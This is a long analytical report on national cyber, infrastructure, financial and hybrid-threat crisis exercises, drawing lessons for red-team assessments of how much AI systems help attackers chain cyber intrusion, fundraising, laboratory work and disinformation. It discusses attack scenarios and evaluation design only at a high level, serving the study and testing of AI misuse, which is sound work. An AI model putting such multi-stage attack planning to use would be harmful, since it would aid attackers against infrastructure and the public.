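The TOPOFF exercises taught less than they could have, even as tests of the response. Until 2007 the government had no system for following up their findings across departments. Agencies made their own plans for improvement, but no department could give orders to another, so problems that involved several of them remained. The DHS Office of Inspector General found in *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009) that known weaknesses reappeared in the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and again in TOPOFF 4. The after-action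 reports of three successive exercises described confusion over the alert levels. The managers of the exercise programme replied that they had no authority to change the alert system.

FEMA then set up a Corrective Action Program, a shared database where each department was to record its progress. A second review, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010), examined whether the 54 corrective actions from TOPOFF 4 were used in planning the next large exercise, NLE 2009. Only ten were relevant to that exercise, and its planners used all ten.

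| Subject of the corrective action | Number | Used in NLE 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 19 | 0 |
| Radiological events | 12 | 0 |
| Response | 12 | 0 |
| Prevention and protection | 10 | 10 |
| Outside the scope of TOPOFF 4 | 1 | 0 |

The low number is partly due to policy. NLE 2009 focused on preventing terrorist attacks, and FEMA argued that testing the same abilities every year would leave others untested. Other agencies also held exercises on radiological response and recovery. FEMA's argument is reasonable for a country that has to prepare for many kinds of emergencies, but changing the abilities tested makes progress hard to measure, because a weakness found in one exercise may not be tested again for years. The ten actions that did carry over were mostly administrative, such as aligning meeting schedules and finding e-mail lists that were easier to edit.

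Responsibility for the corrective actions was a more serious problem than relevance. FEMA entered the actions into the database but could not make anyone carry them out. Some departments never named a person to oversee them, and others did not fill the role when that person left.

Secrecy and delay limited access to the exercise reports. FEMA's exercise staff submitted the full TOPOFF 4 report for review in March 2008, and DHS had still not approved its release a year later. A White House progress report attributed the delay to classification and revisions by several departments. DHS restricted all the full TOPOFF reports to official use and lent them to a limited number of agencies. The public summary of TOPOFF 2 has 14 pages, while The Black Vault, a private archive of government documents, lists the full report at 437.

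The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) urged FEMA to issue after-action reports within six months and to obtain the findings of cabinet-level exercises, which FEMA needed to follow long-term trends. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that FEMA still had no formal way to track corrective actions. FEMA had also completed reviews for only 29% of the disasters between 2017 and 2019, though this is only indirect evidence about exercises because the figure covers real disasters. FEMA launched a new tracking system in 2022, and GAO considers its recommendations carried out. But the results of the National Level Exercises remain unpublished, and the Congressional Research Service still warns that the exercises' benefits may be lost.

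### Two military exercises with a live opponent

Two US military exercises had something that TOPOFF lacked, a red team that made its own decisions.

In Eligible Receiver 97, held without notice in June 1997, a red team from the National Security Agency posed as hackers working for a hostile state. Using publicly available tools, the team broke into real military networks, including those of US Pacific Command. It only simulated the planned attacks on the power supply and emergency telephone lines of American cities. The exercise therefore gave strong evidence that outsiders could get into military computers, but much weaker evidence that they could black out a city, because the link between computer intrusions and power cuts rested on judgement.

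An AI assessment will often have to stop at the same point, for the same good reason. Its organisers should then report the real and simulated stages separately, because a reader told that a red team "attacked networks and power supplies" will assume that both attacks were real.

Millennium Challenge 2002, which cost about $250 million, led to the best-known dispute over how much freedom to allow a red team. US Joint Forces Command used the exercise to try out new ways of fighting, with both live troops and computer simulation. The red commander, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the blue side could not intercept them, and then sank much of the blue fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The controllers restored the ships and continued. When they then restricted his use of air defences, Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

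The organisers had a reasonable case, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise later phases and would have learned nothing from a war that ended in the first days. Van Riper objected that Joint Forces Command would now claim to have tested its ideas against a free opponent. He was right on this point, and the command later acknowledged in its own report that the constraints had in effect scripted the ending.

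Both sides could have had what they wanted if the controllers had declared the first result final and treated the restart as a new event. The rule for rescued runs applies here in reverse, because controllers who undo a red team's success understate what it can do. In an AI assessment, understating this is more dangerous than overstating it because it makes a harmful system look safe.

### What an AI assessment can borrow

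In TOPOFF 2000, a master control cell brought the agencies together so that they could quickly discuss how one agency's actions affected the others. An AI assessment also needs a control cell that can see every domain at once, but it should only watch and record unless safety requires it to speak up, because passing findings between the teams would do the integration work for them.

The evaluation method carries over almost unchanged. TOPOFF's evaluators first collected observations, then reconstructed what had happened and when, and only then asked why. That order suits handoffs between domains, because people in each domain tend to see only their own part and blame the domain before them. The method depends on prepared evaluators, though, and some of the more than 650 at TOPOFF 4 received only a shortened training session the day before.

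A dossier like the Universal Adversary's would also be useful if it specified the attackers' money, skills and contacts but left their actions open. This would address Zhang's complaint that developers describe their imagined attackers too vaguely.

Telling participants the scenario in advance works less well. Organisers can safely explain the rules, software and record-keeping beforehand, but if they also reveal the stages, the laboratory specialist will know which files to expect and can prepare for them, just as the crews in Seattle knew about the radiation. A defending team may need a briefing for its own training, but organisers then learn little about how soon it would have noticed the attack without one.

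The scenario should also be based on what the attacker needs, not on who is taking part. TOPOFF 3 stretched its plot to give the Defense Department a role. Organisers of an AI assessment who have recruited biologists will be tempted to add a laboratory stage, even if the imagined attackers could reach their goal more easily without one. If that stage failed, the whole plan would look harder than it is.

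TOPOFF 2 lasted only five days, so it ended before most of its patients had appeared. Controllers of a simulated attack can skip waiting periods if they deduct the skipped days from the attacker's deadline.

An AI developer has an advantage over FEMA in following up on exercises, because a single company can give one person the power to order a correction and can keep the case open until a new test confirms it. That test should repeat the original scenario and also try a new one. If a developer changes a model because it helped a red team turn stolen files into a laboratory timetable, the next exercise has to include that step again.

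## Exercises on power grids, networks and physical infrastructure

A computer intrusion can cut off a city's electricity, and a power cut can stop its telephones, card payments and water pumps. Operators of these systems practise for such attacks in exercises held every year or two. Three long-running series differ mainly in how they represent the attacker. GridEx gives hundreds of organisations a common script to adapt, and Cyber Storm takes participants through one simulated national cyber incident. In Locked Shields, a live red team attacks computer systems as they run, and the organisers score the defenders.

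### GridEx

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, holds the GridEx exercise every two years with its information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC. ASIS International's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024) describes the planning of the seventh GridEx, held in November 2023. The E-ISAC's planners wrote the core materials, and local planners used them to design exercises for their own organisations. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, reports that participants changed the scenario to match their real operating conditions.

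Staff take part from their normal workplaces. Over two days they receive injects, look up the simulated state of the grid in exercise software, and practise sharing information inside and outside the company. SANS, a cybersecurity training company, says a control cell near Washington manages the exercise. Industry executives and government leaders then hold their own tabletop exercise on the policy questions the scenario raises.

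GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with the executive tabletop a day later. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70% after the organisers added two simpler formats. Gas, water and telecommunications companies also joined.

The GridEx VIII scenario combined cyberattacks, drones, physical incidents at substations and telecommunications failures. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) notes that it also included a sporting event and military threats. SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) reports that the scenario's drones flew at substations and switchyards and contributed to load shedding, in which operators cut power to some customers to keep the rest of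 the grid running.

SkySafe, which sells drone detection, concludes that the exercise "showed that drones can be used to coordinate attacks" on infrastructure. A response exercise cannot show this, because the people who write its script assume that the attack works.

NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reprints three of the recommendations, and each concerns organisations that depend on one another:

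- Military bases and power companies in the United States and Canada should work out together how much reliable electricity the most important defence sites need.
- Reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across whole regions, should make sure they can still reach the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, which links company executives with government, in a large emergency.
- Federal agencies should help companies find technology that they can legally use against drones, and explain what support the government offers.

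Utility Dive reports that NERC also wants clearer guidance on how to detect drones. A utility may be able to see a drone above a substation but still have to wait for someone with the authority to stop it. This is a handoff failure among the defenders, like those in TOPOFF.

NERC applies some findings from one exercise to the next. After GridEx VII it recommended more Canadian involvement and easier ways to take part, and GridEx VIII had both. Like most of the corrections that FEMA's planners used in NLE 2009, these changes improve the exercise more than the response. Communication problems came up after both exercises, involving critical data passing between control centres in 2023 and contact between the coordinators and the council in 2025. NERC will hold GridEx IX in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

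### Cyber Storm and cascading failures

Congress required the Cyber Storm series to strengthen preparedness in government and business, according to *Cyber Storm*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The first exercise, in 2006, had 500 participants. In the ninth, in April 2024, more than 2,200 participants practised responding to an attack on cloud services, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX*. Cloud providers and their customers are each responsible for part of the security, so participants had to know which part was theirs.

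HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026), a reprint of a CISA announcement, describes the 2024 Cyber Storm scenario. An attacker entered networks modelled on those of food and agriculture companies. Deliveries from factories to shops slowed, grocers' payment systems failed, and media reports of delays and errors confused the public. Participants had to regain control of the systems, deal with exposed data and agree on what to tell customers. CISA planned a tenth exercise for autumn 2026, with about 2,000 people.

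In CISA's description of the food scenario, the attacker only had to get into the networks. The payment failures and public confusion followed because food companies, shops and customers depend on each other. This cascade resembles an attack chain that runs from cyber through finance to influence, but unlike the four-stage example, it has no handoffs for an AI system to help with. Organisers of an AI assessment should mark which steps in their scenario happen automatically and which need someone's work, or they may count a long cascade as a long attack chain.

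Choosing where to start a cascade takes work. An attacker who wants to stop food deliveries needs to know which computers matter most to the business. This is an integration step because it requires knowledge of both networks and food distribution. An assessment could test it by asking a red team to pick a target inside a fictional company.

Cyber Storm never touches live systems, although CISA calls it "full-scale". In FEMA's terms it is closer to a functional exercise, since real people respond to simulated network events. It can test whether lawyers, press officers and IT managers make good decisions together, but not whether the IT staff could remove an intruder. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023) lists an objective about incidents with physical effects, but that objective concerns who is responsible for what. In its announcement, CISA supports its claims of success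 mainly with praise from past participants. One state agency said the exercise had improved its posture tenfold, without saying how it measured this.

### Locked Shields and its single score

Locked Shields offers harder evidence because its defenders either keep the systems working or fail to. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn started the exercise in 2010 and holds it annually. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes the latest edition, in which more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations formed 16 teams and took part mostly from their own countries. Each team played a rapid reaction force helping a fictional ally, Berylia.

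At Locked Shields 2026, teams faced about 8,000 attacks over two days on power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems, military command systems and an election system added that year. They also had to handle international law, digital forensics, public communication and national-level decisions. The previous year's teams had to deal with disinformation too, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that a joint team from Latvia and Singapore won in 2026.

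CCDCOE's announcement of the 2026 exercise names these areas but does not explain how many points each is worth. Any single score across several fields takes four steps. The organisers first mark each track in its own terms. Software can check whether a service still works, for example, but a lawyer has to read a legal opinion. They then convert the marks to a common scale, decide how much each track counts, and add up the results. The weights can decide who wins, as these invented marks out of 100 show:

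| Track | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical defence | 90 | 70 |
| Legal advice | 50 | 80 |
| Media | 40 | 80 |
| Strategic decisions | 60 | 70 |
| **Total if technical defence counts for 70% and the others for 10% each** | **78** | **72** |
| **Total if all four count equally** | **60** | **75** |

Adding up marks works well for defenders, because a team that saves three services out of four has achieved something, but it works badly for attackers. A red team in the four-stage example that scored 90 each for raising money, entering the network and spreading the rumour, but 0 for the laboratory task, would average 68 even though its plan had failed.

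A total can also hide a failed handoff. A team's forensic staff might correctly find that the attackers copied the electoral roll, while its lawyers never hear about this and write an excellent opinion about a power cut. Both groups could get full marks. Graders could catch the problem by giving the legal marks only if the opinion uses the forensic finding. An AI assessment needs such a rule at every handoff, and its organisers should report the separate results even if they also publish a total. CCDCOE treats the score as a way to "measure and motivate performance" and describes collaboration as the real goal.

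### AI in recent military exercises

Organisers of military cyber exercises now give participants AI tools, but they have published little about how well the tools work. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, quotes a CCDCOE representative who called language models a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders. The representative had seen the exercise closely but was giving an opinion, not comparing teams with and without AI.

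Crossed Swords, another CCDCOE exercise, trains people to attack as well as defend, and combines cyber operations with special forces, legal advice and information operations. According to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025), the 2025 edition had about 240 participants and two cyber headquarters, each representing a fictional nation.

In the slide presentation *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), the exercise's directors report a small experiment they ran with AI. They put freely available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power, and let the models search the scenario documents and NATO's planning manuals. Participants planned an operation first without AI and then with it. With AI, work that would have taken several hours took seconds, but experts had to check the output for mistakes and gaps, and participants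 needed to know the subject to ask useful questions.

This experiment is relevant to integration because military planners have to turn long documents from several fields into one plan. But its design can't show how much the AI helped. The participants already knew the scenario when they started planning with AI, so they would probably have been faster the second time anyway. The reported saving includes the time taken to produce a draft, but not the time experts spent correcting it. Dall and Hladky also give no figures for errors or for the quality of the finished plans. Having half of the participants start with AI and half without it, then using a new scenario for the second round, would have removed much of the uncertainty with little extra effort.

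In 2026 the organisers added AI agents to the exercise. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes the exercise as training in joint cyber and kinetic operations (those that use physical force). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026) reports that participants in a new training stream built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives approved security organisations access to advanced models. Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) adds that participants worked alongside the agents as operators, with an emphasis on human oversight.

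This account of the agents comes from OpenAI, which supplied the technology. OpenAI does not say which tasks the agents completed, how often people had to step in, or whether any agent passed results from the cyber side to the teams planning physical operations. An exercise that joins cyber and kinetic operations would be a good place to observe such a handoff. OpenAI puts NATO's wider use of its models at up to 300 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) per month, but Sky TG24 points out that this measures volume and not effectiveness.

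The US National Guard's Cyber Shield exercise ran from 12 to 25 July 2026 and had more than 1,000 participants. Its scenario was an attack on electrical power infrastructure, including the industrial control systems that operate physical equipment. SC Media's *National Guard’s Cyber Shield exercise focuses on power sector defense* (2026) reports that the organisers added a physical component this year to a cyber range that simulates the grid. Ramírez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense*, writes that the exercise "incorporated" AI and drones, but does not say who used the AI or for what.

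Accounts of CyberDome, a joint exercise of the Israeli military and US Cyber Command, disagree on whether the attack scenarios used AI. More than 100 specialists, half from each country, worked in mixed teams at a base near Washington. ynet's *מקלדת אל מקלדת* ("Keyboard to Keyboard") reports that the Israeli military had built AI tools to help the defenders monitor, detect, investigate and block attacks. Fabian's *IDF says thousands of cyberattacks on critical systems foiled* also mentions AI only in defence. UA.News' *Israel and US hold first cyber exercise with AI*, which relies on the Jerusalem Post, says the attack scenarios used AI as well.

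AI-assisted attacks in a controlled exercise could provide evidence of how much AI helps an attacker, while better detection tools could not. The Israeli commander's statement that AI has proved itself a "historic force multiplier" in attacks refers to events outside the exercise. None of these accounts gives results.

### Turning the exercises around

To assess an AI system, organisers would have to use these designs to measure attackers. GridEx's distributed play would let them run one scenario against many invented companies. A central team could set the attackers' budget, deadline and goal, and planners at each site could invent a different company with its own files and laboratory equipment. Some versions would be easier than others, so each site would need its own teams without AI to let organisers compare people who faced the same version. The drawback is that many more people would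 see the scenario.

Locked Shields has 16 teams working on the same problem at the same time. Organisers could reverse the exercise by giving 16 red teams identical copies of a defended network and randomly assigning AI to eight of them. Suppose six of the eight teams with AI reached the goal and only two of the others did. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. An exercise as big as Locked Shields could therefore miss a substantial effect. Its live scoring would still be useful, because automatic checks record when each stage succeeds, which helps show how much time a team loses at a handoff.

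Existing red teams are a poor substitute for the attackers that an assessment has to consider. Organisers can rank defenders fairly only if every team faces comparable attacks, so they have to limit how much the red team improvises. Cyber Shield's opposing force copies methods that real attackers have used, which makes the training realistic but does not test whether an attacker could have devised those methods. Expert attackers also already know how to connect the stages of an intrusion, so they may gain little from an AI system that explains it.

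Crossed Swords comes closest to a combined red team, because its participants plan attacks and come from several fields. Headquarters staff connect those fields for them, which a small criminal group would not have. If AI added little to the participants' performance, it might still greatly help people without such support. Organisers could test this by removing the headquarters staff from some teams, giving half of those teams an AI system, and comparing how many usable plans each half produces.

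## Crisis exercises in the financial sector

Banks depend on one another for payments, so a cyberattack on one can quickly become a problem for the whole market. Banks and regulators in the UK and the United States have practised for this together since 2011. Most of these exercises rehearse the response to a scripted attack. Regulators in the UK and the EU also oversee tests in which hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems. These tests are closer to a capability assessment.

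### Waking Shark and SIMEX

Waking Shark II took place in London on 12 November 2013. Keeling, in *Waking Shark II Desktop Cyber Exercise Report to participants*, counts about 220 people, including staff from 14 firms and six operators of market infrastructure, such as clearing houses. Out-Law reports about 100, perhaps because it left out observers and organisers.

The scenario covered three days in four hours. A hostile state disrupted firms' websites and wiped their computers. Faulty price files then made it hard to calculate overnight risk, and problems clearing bonds left firms short of cash. The last day fell on a "triple witching", when three kinds of share-related contracts expire together. The scriptwriters chose that date, but a real attacker would have needed to know about markets as well as networks to choose it, which makes the choice an integration step.

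The exercise showed that nobody was coordinating communication across the whole sector. Some firms didn't know they had to report an incident to both their regulators. No firm contacted the police, who had no representatives in the room. Keeling suggests some participants may have wrongly assumed that posting on the sector's information-sharing platform counted as a report.

Participants disagreed about how hard the scenario was, with some finding the payment problems a major challenge and others seeing little impact. Some felt that the senior coordinating group, once it met, had little to do beyond sharing information. Participants also said that the large audience, and possibly the presence of the regulators, discouraged open discussion. An AI developer's staff could also be reluctant to speak openly in an exercise that a regulator attends.

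Keeling recommended considering a single industry body to coordinate communications. The trade body UK Finance was doing much of this work by the SIMEX18 exercise on 9 November 2018. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) reports that the sector agreed public statements in under an hour, and attributes this to improvements made after the previous exercise, SIMEX16.

In SIMEX18, 29 major firms and infrastructure operators joined conference calls from their own offices as a simulated cyberattack worsened. They then described in writing how they would cope if a globally important bank stayed out of action for a long time. Their answers showed that banks store data in different ways, which limits their ability to take over a disabled competitor's services. Firms also differed widely in how readily they would suspend a service whose data might be corrupt. The Bank planned guidelines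 on suspending services and a playbook for providing them through other channels.

The next exercises covered operational failures more generally. QA Financial's *UK market organises major op resilience exercise* reports that SIMEX 22 lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms. In SIMEX 24, a simulated infrastructure failure forced the whole sector to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024). The announcement contains no findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restart would have worked.

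### The Hamilton series and Sheltered Harbor

The US Treasury develops the Hamilton exercises with the financial industry and other government agencies, including law enforcement. *Exercises*, from the industry's information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, describes them as one-day tabletop exercises that simulate various attacks. One of them explored whether a cyberattack could make the banking system collapse. FedScoop's *Bank regulators briefed on Treasury-led cyber drill* reports that federal and state regulators were briefed on the results, but a Treasury official declined to give the public further details.

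People often credit the Hamilton Series with one concrete result, Sheltered Harbor, a voluntary scheme in which banks and brokers keep protected copies of customers' account data. Compliance Week, a trade publication, writes that the industry created the scheme "based on lessons learned from the Hamilton Series". This is probably right, but confirming it would take a Hamilton after-action report that identifies the problem the scheme addresses, or a record of the decision to set it up.

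Sheltered Harbor members save the data in a common format so that another institution can restore it. This addresses the obstacle UK banks found in SIMEX18. FS-ISAC now runs separate exercises to test the scheme's response procedures, which is better follow-up than most of TOPOFF's findings received.

### Quantum Dawn

Quantum Dawn grew out of a US Department of Homeland Security initiative after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The department led the first exercise and later asked the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body, to continue the series, according to SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn Cybersecurity Exercises*. SIFMA (2026) summarises all eight:

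| Year | Scenario |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Attack on share trading and clearing |
| 2013 | Attack on share trading and clearing |
| 2015 | Attacks on firms and exchanges, then a failed overnight settlement |
| 2017 | Attack on many firms, after a day of practice on a cyber range |
| 2019 | Cyberattacks in several countries |
| 2021 | Ransomware attack by a state on banks that hold securities for clients |
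| 2023 | Outage at a cloud-hosted service for trading US government debt |
| 2025 | Hurricane, cut undersea cable, clearing-house outage and state cyberattack |

The 2011 exercise already covered more than one domain. Global Relay's *Quantum Dawn* recounts that armed attackers tried to force their way into the New York Stock Exchange at the same time as the simulated cyberattack. About 50 organisations took part, compared with 240 in 2021.

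In 2013 the organisers showed each firm a different part of the attack. The newspaper Dawn describes one participant who saw shocking company news without knowing it was fake, while others had failing trading systems or telephones. Firms had to share information with competitors and the authorities to conclude that the whole market was in trouble and needed to close. An AI assessment could use the same arrangement to test whether a system helps specialists combine partial evidence.

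The 2017 exercise, Quantum Dawn IV, again included false news. About 1,000 people from more than 50 institutions took part, according to Deloitte's *Quantum Dawn cybersecurity simulation*. In the scenario, malware corrupted payment messages, and firms then could not send payments at all. SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn IV After Action Report* (2018) adds that attackers hacked a major news outlet and published stories that exaggerated or misstated the damage. The payment failures would have made those stories easier to believe.

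The eighth exercise, from 4 to 6 November 2025, had about 1,000 participants. In the scenario, a hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey, someone cut a transatlantic cable, and ransomware disabled a fictional clearing house. A state then claimed on social media to have cut the cable and launched the ransomware. The claim took almost no effort to make, and it raised the political stakes whether or not it was true. An attacker could make a similar claim so that a minor intrusion looks like part of a larger campaign.

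Nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organisation could handle several crises at once, but this figure comes from polling during a discussion, so it is weak evidence of readiness. Only 35% reported that their essential staff had the passes needed to reach work sites in an emergency, and the scheme that issues them was closing. SIFMA concluded that the cable cut was the hardest part, and that firms needed better maps of their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers. It promised to explore a replacement for the passes and to encourage firms to adopt common rules for reconnecting to a supplier after an attack, but the clearest changes over the years have been to the exercises themselves, such as the cyber range in 2017 and the first global edition in 2019.

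### Hired attackers on live systems

A few months after Waking Shark II, the Bank of England announced that it would simulate cyber attacks on banks. ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* links the plan to the call for a single coordinating body, although simulated attacks on individual banks would not create one. The Bank launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and since January 2025 EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally every three years.

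Both schemes start with a small control team at the bank, which keeps the test secret from the bank's defenders. The team agrees with the regulator on which services matter most and which systems support them. A threat-intelligence company then studies the bank from the outside, as an attacker would. It identifies real groups with a reason to attack the bank and writes scenarios based on their known aims and methods.

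Hired testers turn the scenarios into an attack plan and carry it out against the bank's live systems. TIBER-EU now allows at least 12 weeks for the attack. The testers try to reach agreed targets without causing damage, and the control team can stop them at any time. If they get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as access they failed to obtain. Afterwards, testers and defenders go through the attack together and compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, which its regulator can follow up.

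Naming a real group gives the testers a motive and habits to imitate. As with the dossier from TOPOFF 3, an AI assessment should leave the group's methods open, because AI might let the group do something new. Matching the group's skill level is difficult because professional testers may be much better than the criminals they imitate.

The joint replay would suit a combined red team well, because specialists from every domain could trace errors together. Organisers should hold it only after every run is over, because anyone who has seen it knows too much to take part in a fresh run. They should also count a leg-up as a rescue.

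CBEST and TIBER-EU tests usually do not extend beyond the bank being tested. The testers may prove they could have sent a false payment, but they do not find out how the market would have reacted. SIMEX and Quantum Dawn begin roughly where these tests end. Organisers could connect the two kinds of exercise by starting a market exercise from the access that testers gained, with the bank's name removed, instead of from a scriptwriter's assumption.

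### The 2026 plan to simulate AI attacks

On 15 October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on attacks that use advanced AI. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the decision. A Japanese official said the exercises would test existing procedures and that private banks might join, according to The Indian Express article *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*.

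According to LB.ua's account of a Financial Times report, an unnamed person said the possible scenarios include an attack on infrastructure connected with AI and a cyberattack strengthened by AI. The G7 does not appear to have published the text of the agreement, and there is no sign yet that it has held the exercise.

The plan is separate from an exercise that the G7 had already completed on 18 May 2026. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) describes an exercise that simulated a large cyberattack across all G7 countries and tested improvements identified in earlier simulations, but it does not mention AI in the scenario. A similar exercise in April 2024 involved 23 financial authorities, along with private firms.

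The source quoted by the Financial Times compared the AI tabletop to a flight simulator. The comparison is generous, because a flight simulator reproduces the measured behaviour of an aircraft, while the designers of this exercise will have to estimate what AI adds to an attack on a bank. Dünya's *G7'den bankalara yapay zekâ tatbikatı* reports no plans to attack real systems, so this will be another response exercise.

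A crisis exercise could test whether officials can respond to a cyberattack quickly enough. LB.ua cites an International Monetary Fund warning that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, attackers exploited software flaws on or before the day the flaws were made public, compared with about 20% in 2018. Organisers could run the same attack at two speeds and see which decisions officials no longer have time to make at the faster one.

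An attack on AI infrastructure is a different problem because the AI system is the target. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. One failure could therefore affect many banks at once, even if the attackers used no AI.

### Markets, rumours and confidential results

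The financial exercises could improve the last stage of the four-stage example, the false rumour. A rumour's effect depends partly on what else is going wrong, so organisers can test it with and without a payment failure. Suppose they ask simulated customers whether they would withdraw their money, with these invented results:

| | No payment failure | Payment failure |
|---|---|---|
| **No rumour** | 2% | 15% |
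| **False rumour** | 6% | 35% |

Alone, the rumour adds 4 percentage points and the payment failure adds 13. Together they add 33, so 16 points come from the combination, which separate tests of the cyber and influence stages would miss. Real customers might behave differently, but the comparison would show whether the two domains need testing together.

Payment dependencies are harder to model. The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test asked providers and users of wholesale financial services to model a suspected attack on settlement, a confirmed attack and a longer attack. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that participants did not fully understand how the effects could lead to financial instability. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) adds that customers may not be able to replace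 or move a disrupted wholesale payment service. If participants struggle to predict these effects, a red team's claim that its attack would cause a market panic needs careful checking.

The sector also has a workable way to share results. The SIMEX18 report publishes common findings and leaves each firm to handle its own findings privately. After Waking Shark II, banks could obtain the exercise materials and run the scenario themselves. AI developers could similarly share failures at handoffs without revealing which model failed or the details of the attack.

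### Money as a means to something else

In these exercises, attackers disrupt the financial system. Unlike the four-stage example, none of the published scenarios covers what stolen money is used for next.

MGR Online's *G7 จี้โต้เกาหลีเหนือ หลังแฮกเกอร์ขโมยคริปโต 2 พันล้านดอลลาร์ในปีเดียว* (2026) reports that hackers linked to North Korea stole at least $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Some posed as recruiters or investors, while others took jobs at the companies they were targeting. The security company CrowdStrike judges that nearly all the money probably goes to military programmes. North Korea denies the accusations. If CrowdStrike is right, the chain runs from deception through computer intrusion and finance to weapons, and an exercise that ended with the theft would fail to test all of it.

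An AI assessment could fill this gap by using an invented currency on a closed payment system. The finance team would have to raise money and get it past simulated bank controls, and the laboratory team could spend only what arrived in time. Graders would record how much was stolen, how much was left to spend and how long the money took to become available. If the finance team stole enough but the laboratory team received too little, the failure would have occurred while moving the money. A fraud test that ended at the theft would not detect this.

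Organisers would need specialists in money laundering and financial crime to design this stage and judge the results. Banks employ many of these specialists, but organisers have little reason to invite them to an exercise focused on keeping payments running.

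## NATO and EU exercises on hybrid threats

A hybrid threat is a mix of hostile acts, such as cyber intrusion, disinformation, sabotage and economic pressure, that stops short of open war. In September 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on hybrid threats by 470 votes to 129. According to Diena.lt's *EP ragina hibridines atakas pripažinti karo forma, didžiausia grėsme įvardija Rusiją*, the resolution describes hybrid operations as coordinated state actions in several domains at once, often carried out through proxies and designed to look like isolated incidents. A government may therefore have to establish that it is under attack before it can decide how to respond.

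NATO and the EU both rehearse for hybrid threats, mostly through desk-based exercises for officials. The scenarios cover more domains than those of the grid and banking exercises, but the organisers publish much less about what happened.

### NATO's crisis management exercises

NATO has run its Crisis Management Exercise (CMX) since 1992. The 24th, CMX25, took place from 13 to 18 March 2025 and rehearsed how the allies consult one another and make decisions. Civilian and military staff took part from their capitals, NATO headquarters and the alliance's two strategic commands, without deploying any forces. It was close to what FEMA calls a functional exercise. NATO described the scenario only as complex, civil-military and "set in a hybrid environment".

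According to the Hungarian Ministry of Defence, one of its senior officials acted as national director, managing the work of other ministries, the armed forces, the police, the security services and Hungary's delegation to NATO. In Brussels, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, made decisions based on proposals from its committees. A warning from one country's police might therefore pass through a ministry, a delegation and a committee before the Council acted on it. A campaign that crosses domains and borders creates many such handoffs among the defenders.

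### EU Integrated Resolve

The EU's main crisis exercise, EU Integrated Resolve, ran in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Council (representing member governments), the European Commission and the European External Action Service (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service) lead it together.

The 2024 edition ran from 30 September to 25 October, according to EEAS's *EU Integrated Resolve 2024 Exercise* (2024). In the first phase, participants practised defence planning and dealt with a consular crisis, in which citizens abroad need help. In the second, hybrid attacks disrupted electricity and communications, and participants had to evacuate people from a conflict zone, according to The Baltic Times' *EU practices dealing with massive hybrid attacks as part of crisis exercise* (2024). ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that 24 member states, the United States and Norway took part. Ambassadors debated the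 crisis and activated the EU's arrangements for joint political decisions.

The 2026 edition again had two phases and ran from 19 October to 20 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU concludes major crisis drill tackling hybrid threats, NATO coordination testing* (2026). Some accounts give only 16 to 20 November, probably the dates of the second phase, when participants faced hybrid scenarios in several countries.

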